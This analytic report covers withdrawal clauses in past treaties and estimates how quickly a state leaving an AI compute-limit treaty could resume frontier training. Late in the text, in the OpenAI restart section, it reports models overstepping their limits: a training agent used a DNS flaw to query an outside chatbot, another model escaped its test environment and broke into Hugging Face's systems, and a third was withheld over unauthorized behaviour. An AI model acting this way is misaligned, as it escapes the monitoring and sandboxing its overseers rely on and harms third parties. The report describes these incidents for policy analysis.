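North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and had only suspended the rest. The joint statement of June 1993 gives this claim some support, because it refers to suspending the withdrawal for as long as North Korea thought necessary. However, the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice and has no provision for pausing one. If North Korea had revoked its notice in 1993, it had to begin a new three-month period in 2003.

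The reasons North Korea gave in 2003 also differed from those in its 1993 notice. In 1993 it cited a military exercise by the United States and South Korea and the alleged bias of the IAEA's inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev consider both reasons inadequate even then. Such exercises were routine, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. In 2003 North Korea complained instead that President Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was preparing a pre-emptive strike. It could rely on the 1993 notice and the reasons in it, or give new reasons and wait three months, but it could hardly give new reasons and count the time it had waited under the old notice.

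The dispute over the single day may no longer matter much because, as Bunn and Timerbaev acknowledge, even a new three-month notice starting in January 2003 would have expired long ago. They still regard the withdrawal as defective because of the reasons given for it, which they think the Security Council was entitled to judge. This reading is hard to reconcile with the word "decides" in the clause, and the United States did not adopt it. At the treaty's 2005 review conference, the United States described withdrawal as a sovereign right.

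#### The Security Council and North Korea's status

The Council had no more success in 2003 than in 1993. China again insisted on negotiations, and Russia supported it. The Council discussed the matter on 9 April, the day before a new three-month notice would have run out, and took no action. Bunn and Rhinelander argue that it could still act after the notice expired, because its authority over threats to peace comes from the UN Charter and not from the NPT. The end of a notice period therefore does not have to end the Council's legal power to respond. However, Christopher Ford, US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation until January 2021, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that China held off any measure until North Korea's first nuclear test. Increasingly severe sanctions followed between 2006 and 2017.

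The other parties never settled whether North Korea had left the NPT. Displaying its name plate at conferences would have implied that it was still a member, and discarding the plate would have implied that its exit was valid. Ford describes how the organizers kept the plate behind the chair's desk.

The date of the first banned act is also uncertain. The NPT forbids North Korea to make nuclear weapons as well as test them, and North Korea said in February 2005 that it already had some. The 2006 test is only the first public proof. A banned act under a compute limit could also happen well before anyone outside can confirm it.

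The two episodes suggest that a notice period is most useful as a deadline for bargaining. In 1993 it prompted talks that led to years of restraint on plutonium. In 2003 there was no time for talks, although another 89 days probably would not have changed China's position.

### Iran's threat to leave the NPT

Iran has not given notice of withdrawal from the NPT, but its parliament has been considering it since autumn 2026. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and attacked the country again on 28 February 2026. A memorandum signed on 18 June 2026 was supposed to end the fighting, but the sixty days it allowed for negotiating a final agreement passed without one.

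Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reported for Reuters on 9 September that the board had referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years, for breaching its non-proliferation obligations. Iran had warned that it would retaliate. Murphy added that the Council was unlikely to do much because Russia and China, which are Iran's allies, hold vetoes. Any withdrawal notice from Iran would go to the same divided Council, which had failed to act on North Korea.

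Eleven days later, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Its sponsor, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, filed it under the most urgent procedure and argued that, after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm.

The government has been more cautious. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the secretariat of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT and that the decision depended on American behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). He also said that Iran still respected the late supreme leader Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons, but that nobody knew what the future would bring.

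Members of Iran's parliament were still pressing for withdrawal in mid-November, when a senior member called it "a serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Most recently, on 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, the chair of parliament's national security committee, said that members had registered several withdrawal bills and that parliament would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

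None of these bills counts as notice. If Iran gave notice on 10 December 2026, its withdrawal would take effect on 10 March 2027. Iran would have a stronger case for withdrawing than North Korea had, because attacks on nuclear facilities are plainly related to the subject of the treaty. Ford wrote that no state had yet made a serious case that it had to leave to survive, but that was before the attacks.

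If Iran gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, other governments might learn very little about what it did in the three months before withdrawal took effect. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called leaving the treaty unwise and said on 18 November that the agency's inspectors were working only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'da NPT'den çekilme çağrılarını akıllıca bulmadı* (2026). With so little access for inspectors, other governments would have to rely on their own intelligence.

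Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of Azizi's committee who opposed the bill, said that Iran, on guidance from higher officials, would not withdraw. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports his own view that Iran should leave only if it had a nuclear weapon, because simply announcing or debating an exit could further harm the country. A state that followed this advice would break the treaty in secret and give notice afterwards, so a notice period of any length would protect nobody.

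### Whether open preparation is warning enough

Permitted preparation is work that a state can lawfully complete during its notice period. In the American and Japanese cases, it included design, research and clearing a site, and it shortened the time between the effective date and the first banned act. On this evidence, drafters cannot assume that a departing state will wait until the effective date to start work.

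Allowing states to prepare openly before a withdrawal takes effect can be seen as an advantage, because the other parties can see what is coming and a state that may prepare lawfully has less reason to do it in secret. The Pentagon announced its cruise missile test about five months ahead, and anyone could follow the plans for Fort Greely. Britain and Japan both prepared lawfully, and Britain was building battleships ten months before Japan. The parties to a treaty that banned all preparation would also have to define and detect it, which is hard when the same shipyard or laboratory does permitted work.

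The argument holds only if the warning is specific enough to act on. Other states learned from Japan's notice that it wanted a larger navy, but Japan kept the *Yamato*'s design secret for years. Building sites are easier to see than drawings and calculations. Under a compute limit, satellite images would probably reveal a large new data centre, but not whether a developer had finished the data and code for a training run.

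Warning is also of little use to parties that cannot agree on a response. The Security Council knew in March 1993 what North Korea intended, but took two months to agree on a request. Russia knew when the American missile test would come but could not stop it. Britain did better because it could order ships on its own, and because the treaty no longer bound it once Japan had left.

Finally, states often began preparing before they gave notice. Japan's designers started about two months before, the contractors at Fort Greely more than three months before, and the American missile researchers more than a year before. Other governments could see the work in Alaska and read about the missile research, so they had some warning before the formal notice. But a departing state chooses when to give notice, and it can wait until the slowest part of its preparation is over.

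## Exits that were reversed, delayed or renegotiated during the wait

Governments sometimes change course during a notice period. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court to try war crimes, genocide and similar offences, provides the fullest record. Ten states have given the required one year's notice. Three revoked their notice before it took effect, Burundi and the Philippines left, and five are still waiting to leave as of early December 2026. Longer waits did not stop the United States from leaving the International Labour Organization after two years or the United Kingdom from leaving the European Union after nearly three.

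| State and treaty | Notice | Exit due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ILO | November 1975 | November 1977 | Left, rejoined in February 1980 |
| South Africa, Rome Statute | 19 October 2016 | 19 October 2017 | Revoked on 7 March 2017 after a court ruling |
| Burundi, Rome Statute | 27 October 2016 | 27 October 2017 | Left |
| The Gambia, Rome Statute | 10 November 2016 | 10 November 2017 | Revoked on 10 February 2017 by a new government |
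| United Kingdom, European Union | 29 March 2017 | 29 March 2019 | Left on 31 January 2020 after three extensions |
| Philippines, Rome Statute | 17 March 2018 | 17 March 2019 | Left |
| United States, Paris Agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | Left, rejoined after 107 days |
| United States, Paris Agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Left |
| Hungary, Rome Statute | 2 June 2025 | 2 June 2026 | Revoked on 29 May 2026 by a new government |

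### Courts and elections under the Rome Statute

South Africa's dispute with the ICC began in 2015, when Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, visited the country. The court had indicted him, and members must arrest anyone it indicts, but al-Bashir claimed immunity as a sitting head of state. The government did not arrest him and later gave notice of withdrawal, saying it wanted to resolve "conflicting international law obligations", as Helfer reports. An opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, sued. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the government had needed Parliament's approval before giving notice, and ordered it to revoke the notice. The government complied two weeks later.

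The ruling dealt only with procedure, and the governing party had the majority in Parliament to approve a new notice. The government introduced a bill for that purpose in December 2017 but never gave notice again, so the lawsuit delayed the exit long enough for the government's interest in leaving to fade.

In the Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh lost an election three weeks after giving notice, refused to leave office, and fled in January 2017 when neighbouring states sent troops. The new president, Adama Barrow, revoked the notice within weeks of taking office.

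Hungary revoked its withdrawal from the International Criminal Court (ICC) four days before it was due to take effect. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced the withdrawal on 3 April 2025 while hosting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the ICC wants on war crimes charges, and Hungary gave formal notice on 2 June. Péter Magyar won the election of 12 April 2026 in a landslide after campaigning on the rule of law and better relations with the EU, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Road Back to the Rule of Law Runs Through the ICC* (2026). His cabinet took office on 12 May and published its decision to stay in the court on 22 May, according to Brussels Signal's *Hungary to stay in International Criminal Court, reversing Orbán-era exit* (2026). Parliament passed the bill by 133 votes to 37 on 27 May, under a fast-track procedure. The depositary's record, the United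 Nations' *Hungary* (2026), dates the revocation to 29 May.

Luck played a large part in this. If Orbán's government had given notice on the day it announced the exit, Hungary would have left nine days before the election. Even from the actual date of notice, an eleven-month notice period would have ended after the election but before the new cabinet took office.

Burundi and the Philippines, the two states that left, had governments with more to fear from the court. Its prosecutor was already examining killings by Burundi's security forces and killings in the anti-drug campaign of the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte. Opposition senators in the Philippines argued that the president could not withdraw without the legislature, much the same argument that had succeeded in South Africa. The Philippine Supreme Court dismissed their case as moot in March 2021, two years after the exit had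 taken effect. Duterte's term lasted until 2022, so no election could have replaced him before the exit took effect.

The ICC made some use of the wait even when the member still left. Its judges authorized an investigation of Burundi on 25 October 2017, two days before the exit, and held that Burundi therefore still had a duty to cooperate. The Philippines' withdrawal did not protect former president Duterte from charges over killings before it took effect. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, reported in September that he was in ICC detention, with opening statements due in November.

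### Five exits still pending

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced on 22 September 2025 that they were leaving the ICC. The notice period began only when they deposited formal notices. Niger did so on 18 June 2026, as Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Parliamentarians urge Niger to stay in the International Criminal Court* explains, and the other two followed on 24 June. They will remain members until June 2027, about 21 months after the announcement. A revocation would probably require another coup or a change of policy by the present rulers, since neither courts nor voters can force one.

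Venezuela gave notice on 24 July 2026 and Chad on 27 July, according to the Dutch government's table of the parties (Verdragenbank, *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*). Venezuela's foreign minister called the decision "irrevocable" (ICTJ, *Venezuela Notifies UN of Withdrawal from ICC, Alleging 'Bias'*, 2026). But the UN accepted revocations from South Africa, the Gambia and Hungary, and would presumably accept one from a later Venezuelan government. The ruling party and the opposition are in US-supported talks, so a change of government before the withdrawal takes effect in July 2027 is conceivable.

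Chad's case shows that outside pressure can also push a state to leave. Chad's foreign minister said that an American official had asked the country on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and Chad gave notice four days later. Quell describes a wider American campaign to persuade the court's members to leave. A year's notice gives the United States as much time to persuade a wavering government to go through with leaving as it gives the court's supporters to persuade it to stay.

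### The United States and the Paris Agreement

President Trump announced the first American exit from the Paris Agreement on 1 June 2017. The agreement's lock-in delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Joe Biden won. Biden applied to rejoin when he took office in January, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021.

The lock-in did the most to shorten the US absence. Without it, Trump could have given notice on the day he announced the withdrawal and left in June 2018, and the United States would have been out for about 32 months instead of three and a half. The notice period ended 77 days before Biden took office, too early for him to revoke the notice. A 15-month period would have given him time to do so.

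*Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim 2024), a study of exit clauses in investment treaties, concludes that the exit clauses in the Paris Agreement "essentially muted the real impact" of the US withdrawal. The clauses preserved American membership but had less effect on American policy. When Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, he said that the United States would stop implementing the agreement that day, including its emissions target and its payments to a UN climate fund. The agreement does not legally oblige a party to meet its target, so the government could abandon the policy long before it left. A compute limit in an AI treaty would constrain a party more, because it would be a legal obligation.

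The lock-in had expired by 2025, and Trump's second administration gave notice a week after taking office. The exit took effect a year later, with three years of the term remaining. No presidential election fell within the notice period, and a successor can apply to rejoin in January 2029 at the earliest. Trump's administrations gave one year's notice both times, but voters had a say during the first notice period only because the lock-in had delayed the notice until late in his term.

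### The United States and the International Labour Organization

The United States gave the ILO two years' notice of withdrawal in November 1975. It complained that the organization had become politicized and applied its labour standards selectively, and that officials from communist states were sitting as if they represented independent unions and employers. The United States paid about a quarter of the ILO's budget, which gave it some leverage.

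The United States left the ILO in November 1977 and returned in February 1980, which agrees with Helfer's earlier account of the episode. In a 2018 lecture, Helfer mistakenly said that the ILO changed its policies before the two years ran out and that the United States remained a member.

The correction matters because the ILO would otherwise be the best example of a long notice period that led to a bargain before the withdrawal took effect. The presidency changed parties in an election during the two-year notice period, and Jimmy Carter could have revoked the notice that Gerald Ford's administration had given. Carter let it run, with the support of the main American union federation. The ILO's annual conference in June 1977, the last before the deadline, had disappointed American officials. Carter rejoined only after the United States had been out for 27 months, saying that the ILO had returned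 to its original purposes. The loss of American money may have influenced the ILO more than the threat of losing it.

### Brexit's clock

The United Kingdom gave notice on 29 March 2017, which set a default exit date of 29 March 2019. Its Parliament repeatedly rejected the withdrawal agreement, and the other members granted three extensions:

- in March 2019, to 12 April
- in April 2019, to 31 October
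- in October 2019, to 31 January 2020

For the first twenty months after the United Kingdom gave notice, it was unclear whether it could revoke that notice. Article 50 does not mention revocation, and lawyers disagreed. On 10 December 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member could revoke its notice without the others' consent, as long as no withdrawal agreement had entered into force and the two years, with any extension, had not run out. The revocation had to be unequivocal and unconditional, so a state could not use it just to restart the two-year period.

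No British government used this right. The extra ten months gave a new prime minister time to renegotiate part of the agreement, and a general election held during the wait, in December 2019, returned a majority for leaving on the new terms.

### How much time a reversal needs

Of the three states that revoked their withdrawals from the Rome Statute, the Gambia did so after three months, South Africa after four and a half, and Hungary after almost twelve. A six-month notice period would have been long enough for the Gambia and South Africa but not for Hungary. Under the NPT's three-month notice period, South Africa and Hungary would have left before they revoked, and the Gambia would have revoked on the day its exit was due.

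These intervals depended on a court's calendar and on election dates, which have nothing to do with any treaty. American presidential terms offer a simple way to see how little a notice period of ordinary length can rely on them. If a government gave notice at a random point in a four-year term, the chance that the next inauguration would fall within a notice period of *n* months would be *n*/48:

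- 3 months: about 6%
- 6 months: 12.5%
- 12 months: 25%

Even these figures are generous, because an inauguration does not always bring in a new president, and a new president may also want to leave, as Carter did. A government can also choose when to give notice. One that does so in its first week, as Trump's did in 2025, has nearly four years before voters can replace it. To guarantee an election before the exit takes effect, the notice period would have to be about as long as a term of office, and few states would accept that in a treaty on a fast-moving technology.

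Courts can act sooner, but American judges have been unwilling to stop a president from leaving a security treaty. When Carter gave a year's notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. The year gave three courts time to rule on the case, and the Supreme Court dismissed it in December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty ended. In June 2002, 32 members of the House of Representatives sued over the ABM Treaty two days before the US withdrawal took effect. A judge dismissed their case in December, when construction in Alaska had been under way for six months.

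Bargaining can move quickly because the governments involved set its timetable. North Korea halted its first withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nine days after direct talks began, but the United States and the International Labour Organization failed to settle their dispute in two years. Governments are more likely to make concessions when a deadline is close, so a longer notice period may mostly postpone serious talks.

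### The exits nobody can count

The Rome Statute requires a year's notice, and three of the five states that gave notice stayed. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and because all five had the same notice period, they cannot show whether a longer period would have kept more members or a shorter one fewer.

Selection also skews the record, because governments deterred by a long wait never give notice and so do not appear in it. A long wait could also attract notices from governments that are bluffing, since they have more time to back down before they lose anything. Their revocations would then make long notice look more effective than it is. Helfer's count of 1,547 exits leaves out revoked notices, so it cannot provide the missing comparison. Huikuri and Shim argue that exit clauses matter because they affect when a state leaves once it has decided to go, and they do not assume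 that easier clauses lead to more exits.

A state can also usually rejoin a treaty after leaving. If Hungary had left the ICC on 2 June 2026, Magyar's government would probably have rejoined within months, so the notice period may have spared Hungary only a short gap in membership. A gap of 107 days does limited harm to the ICC or the Paris Agreement, but under a compute limit, a state could use that time to train a model and keep it after rejoining.

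### A state that leaves to get ahead

The governments that revoked their notices gave up very little by staying. Leaving the ICC had suited Jammeh and Orbán personally, and their successors had no reason to want it. A new government would have more reason to go through with leaving an AI treaty, because a lead in frontier AI would be valuable to it even if its party had opposed the withdrawal. Similarly, no later American administration returned to the ABM Treaty or the INF Treaty, although the presidency changed parties after each exit.

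Elections and independent courts would also restrain some parties to an AI treaty much more than others. China has no competitive national elections, and its courts do not overrule the leadership on foreign policy. During a year's notice, there would be some chance of a domestic reversal in the United States but very little in China. In the investment treaties that Huikuri and Shim studied, democracies that export capital dealt with a similar imbalance by demanding longer commitments from autocratic partners than from democratic ones. These terms bind both sides equally, though, so the democracy gives up some of its own freedom to leave. The United States would do the same if it sought a long notice period as protection against China.

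Bargaining is the most likely way to stop a strategic exit, but whether it works depends on why the state is leaving. If a party fears that an outsider is catching up, the others can offer to put joint pressure on the outsider or raise the limit for everyone. A party that expects to win a race wants the lead itself, which the others can hardly offer. They could threaten sanctions or promise a share in the benefits of permitted AI, but each month of lawful preparation would bring the departing state closer to the lead, so keeping it in the treaty would probably take larger concessions as the notice period ran.

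## How quickly a departing state could resume frontier AI development

A state whose data centres were still running could probably produce a model above a treaty's compute limit between six weeks and 15 months after it began preparing. This would take roughly 3.5 to 20 months if its chips were in storage, and 5.5 months to three years if it had to build new data centres. Each range is the sum of estimates for separate steps. No state has ever halted frontier AI development and then resumed it, so several of the estimates are assumptions, marked with an asterisk.

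| Step, in months | Data centres intact | Chips in storage | Building anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get enough chips running | 0* to 3* | 2* to 8* | 4 to 24 |
| Recruit staff and update code | Overlaps with the step above | Overlaps | Overlaps |
| Training run | 1* to 9 | 1* to 9 | 1* to 9 |
| Further training and testing | 0.5* to 3* | 0.5* to 3* | 0.5* to 3* |
| Restart time | 1.5 to 15 | 3.5 to 20 | 5.5 to 36 |

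The low figures matter most to the other parties, because the departing state chooses when to give notice and can prepare beforehand. The high figures apply if it leaves unprepared or has setbacks.

### Chips, power and buildings

A frontier training run needs a very large number of chips working together, in a building that can power and cool them. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to measure how long such buildings take to build. According to figures Finke took from its database in April 2026, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned site of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, would take twelve months.

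The twelve-month figure is a target for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which Quartz (2026) listed among five gigawatt sites due to open in 2026. The four-month record was probably set at xAI's first Memphis site, a former Electrolux factory. Builders on an empty plot spend most of the first year levelling the ground, laying foundations and putting up the structure, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's blog. xAI avoided this work by buying the factory. A state with no suitable building is unlikely to match the record.

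Both figures also leave out the months a developer may have spent on planning, buying land and ordering chips, because Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing or construction becomes visible. It counts a site as operational at the first sign that it is drawing power. The date on which a site reaches a gigawatt is approximate too, since permits and images arrive irregularly and Epoch AI's estimate of a site's cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two.

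Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the table uses two years as its upper figure for construction. Some projects will take longer. In a review of OpenAI's Stargate sites, Epoch AI pointed to the difficulty of financing and equipping them, and to local opposition, as in Lordstown, Ohio, which has banned future data centres. A national government could probably override a town's ban, but it would find it harder to obtain transformers or chips quickly.

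Electricity limits some countries far more than others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of American generating capacity and 2.5 per cent of China's, but about half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. A one-gigawatt site would take about 3 per cent of Britain's capacity. Most countries would therefore have enough power to train one large model, but not to match the whole American industry.

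A state can order chips and arrange a power supply while the builders work, so these steps add time only if they finish last.

### Staff, code and stored models

The time needed to reassemble a research team is the hardest to estimate. If a treaty allows smaller models, developers will keep many of their engineers, who will go on maintaining the code and training models below the limit. If it stops most AI work, those people will move to other jobs or other countries. Either way, a state can recruit staff and update its code while it builds or reinstalls its computers, so reassembling the team is likely to add to the delay only if the data centres are ready first.

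A state that has kept a model's weights, the numbers inside it, can load the model onto working chips almost at once. Stored weights can also shorten the training run, because a developer can continue training an old model instead of starting a new one. How much this helps depends on whether the treaty limits a model's total training computation or the computation used in each run. Under a total limit, a stored model that stopped just short of the limit needs only a little more training to cross it. Under a per-run limit, the state needs a full-sized run.

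### The training run

Epoch AI found that training time for 38 frontier language models released after 2020 has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It found slower growth for notable AI models of all kinds, by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010.

Training for longer eventually stops paying. A run that lasts *L* years gathers computation in proportion to *L*, but by the time it ends, its algorithms and chips are *L* years out of date. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance. Together that is a factor of about 4.05 a year. The value of a run is then proportional to *L* ÷ 4.05^*L*, which is highest when

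*L* = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

This matches Epoch AI's own median, which has a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that length in May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. Extending the trend backwards gives a length of about seven and a half months for a typical frontier run in December 2026.

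A state racing to finish before others respond would care less about value for money, so it could use more chips to finish sooner. The table below assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about the rate an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in training.

| Size of the run | With 100,000 chips | With 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
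| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days |

The shortest times are unrealistic because a small run cannot use a million chips efficiently. A million H100s would also draw more than a gigawatt. Still, the training run can take anywhere from almost no time to most of a year, depending on where the treaty sets its limit and how many chips the state has kept.

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a state with 100,000 working chips could exceed the limit within a day. The resulting model would not be very dangerous in itself, since anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with more computation than that. The other parties would worry more about what the state did next. Finke assumes a much higher ceiling, roughly the computation that one American data centre contributes to a current frontier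 run. Exceeding it would probably take weeks or months. The restart times given here are for a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be a serious attempt to build a powerful model rather than the first technical breach of a low limit.

A training run can start once enough chips are working, even if the rest are not. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run, so a state building a large site could start training in its first finished hall.

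### Further training and testing

After the main training run, developers usually put a model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens what works. Then they test it. These steps cannot begin in earnest until the main run has produced a usable model, though a developer can prepare the tasks and tests beforehand. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. Some of that delay is for commercial reasons, so it is only a rough guide to how long the technical work takes.

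OpenAI's recent models give a better idea of how long testing takes. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety rules. It ran more evaluations and confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, 25 days later. A later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed testing, and OpenAI held it back in late September because its greater persistence in finishing tasks had to be weighed against unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

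For a treaty's purposes, though, GPT-6.1 Astra already existed. A developer can use a model it withholds from customers, and a government that wanted one for research or military work could skip the tests a company needs before selling it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but a state that had just left a treaty to get ahead might skip this too. The table therefore allows as little as two weeks for this step, assuming a government willing to take risks.

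### How fast OpenAI restarted

OpenAI's two pauses of its most advanced work in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of how fast an intact developer can restart.

The more clear-cut pause began on 20 September. An AI agent working on a training task found a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives this account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own reports, including *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, eleven days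 after the pause began, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026).

OpenAI resumed work only gradually after its summer pause. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, says the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was checking research jobs one by one before restarting them. More than six weeks after the response began, many jobs were still waiting for new security measures and the largest planned run was on hold.

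Security repairs took up much of the time in both cases. The chips still had power, the engineers were at work, and the code was current. A developer can also usually resume an interrupted training run from a saved copy of the model. A state that skipped these repairs might therefore restart an intact laboratory in less than eleven days.

Restarting after a national halt that had lasted for years would be harder. Engineers would have left, and those who stayed would have had no recent practice with very large runs. Companies would have put their chips to other uses and might have to break contracts to get them back. Several developers might have to pool their equipment. The eleven days are good evidence for the low end of the range for intact data centres, where the state has lost almost nothing, but very weak evidence of how quickly a state that has dismantled its clusters could resume.

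### Three starting positions

Suppose a state used its data centres during the treaty years to answer users' questions and train small models, which would keep its staff in practice and its machines in working order. The low estimate is then about six weeks, in which the state immediately switches a million chips to a large run, trains for a month and spends two weeks on further training. The high estimate is 15 months, with three months to free enough chips and recruit the missing specialists, nine months of training on fewer chips, and three months of testing. Much of the difference comes from how many chips the state can spare.

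If the treaty had instead required chips to be taken out of service and stored, returning them to service might take two to eight months. When Epoch AI cannot directly observe when a site first began operating, it allows 150 days between the completion of the roof and the start of operation, to cover fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. The lower figure assumes that the state's buildings still had working power and cooling, so it could skip some of this work. The upper figure adds three months to Epoch AI's five, for collecting chips dispersed among many sites, testing them and replacing those that no longer worked. These are the weakest numbers in the table because no published measurement covers the reinstallation of an entire stored cluster.

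A state that must build from scratch could match the four-month record only if it already had an empty factory, a power connection and a supply of chips. If it has no chips, its restart time depends mainly on who will sell them. Three years is not a firm upper limit, because a state that cannot buy chips may be unable to restart at all.

Putting chips in storage adds about two to five months of delay compared with leaving the data centres intact. That is considerable in a close race; Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. But storage delays the state much less than preventing it from having the chips in the first place.

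Finke also uses the two construction figures to recommend a notice period. But the figures cover only construction time, and a state that has to build must still train its model afterwards.

### What shortens the restart during a treaty

Restart time will change over the life of a treaty. The number of chips a state has will probably affect it most directly. Doubling the chips roughly halves the time a training run takes, and a compute limit on training does not by itself stop anyone from buying chips for permitted work. Newer chips also shorten training, since the same money buys more performance each year.

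Better algorithms make the first model above a FLOP limit more capable, but they do not shorten the time a state needs to cross the limit, because performing 10²⁷ operations takes just as long. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of 3 each year, they would be 27 times more efficient after three years, and a result that once took a nine-month run would take about ten days on the same chips. A restart that looked slow when the parties signed could therefore produce a dangerous model very quickly.

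AI could also speed up research into better algorithms, though forecasters disagree sharply about how soon. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means AI that improves itself) that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the trend. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's report suggests Anthropic has already met it.

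Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 below 4 per cent. The researchers all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

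The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a broader goal than replacing AI researchers, so the forecasts are somewhat closer than their dates suggest.

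Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a treaty that limited compute would be one. Even under that limit, AI models that existed when the treaty began could continue to do research unless the treaty restricted that too. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a restart time measured in 2026 might be out of date before the treaty entered into force. If Erdil is right, restart time would change more gradually, mainly as states bought more chips.

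Even rapid automation would shorten some steps more than others. The slowest restart with intact data centres would take 15 months, with three for preparation, nine for training and three for further work. If AI made the preparation and further work go 1.7 times as fast, those six months would shrink to about three and a half. The training run would still take nine months, so the total would fall only to about 12.5 months. Builders and power companies would not speed up much either, at least until AI could do physical work.

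The state might, however, choose a shorter run if research were faster, because a long run would go out of date sooner. If algorithms improved by a factor of 9 a year instead of 3, the most worthwhile run would last 1 ÷ ln(9 × 1.35) years, or just under five months.

A departing state may also benefit from another state's research. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A government that already had either would restart from a point well beyond what its own laboratories had reached.

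### What lengthens it

A treaty can also make a restart slower, but the measures that do so affect different steps and last for different lengths of time.

Losing staff would probably slow a restart most if everything else were in place. Engineers learn to run very large clusters by doing it, and a state cannot order that experience from a supplier. The delay would grow with each year of the treaty. It would be shorter if developers kept training models just below the limit, which requires much of the same knowledge, and shorter still if AI took over more of the engineering.

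Dismantling clusters causes a delay that other parties can check more easily, because a state must reinstall the racks, cooling and network before it can train a model. Chips also become outdated in storage. Epoch AI assumes that developers will not use a chip design for a frontier run again once it has gone more than seven months without one. That is true in a fast-moving market where better chips are available, but a state leaving a treaty might accept old chips and use more of them, particularly if its rivals had been storing the same chip designs.

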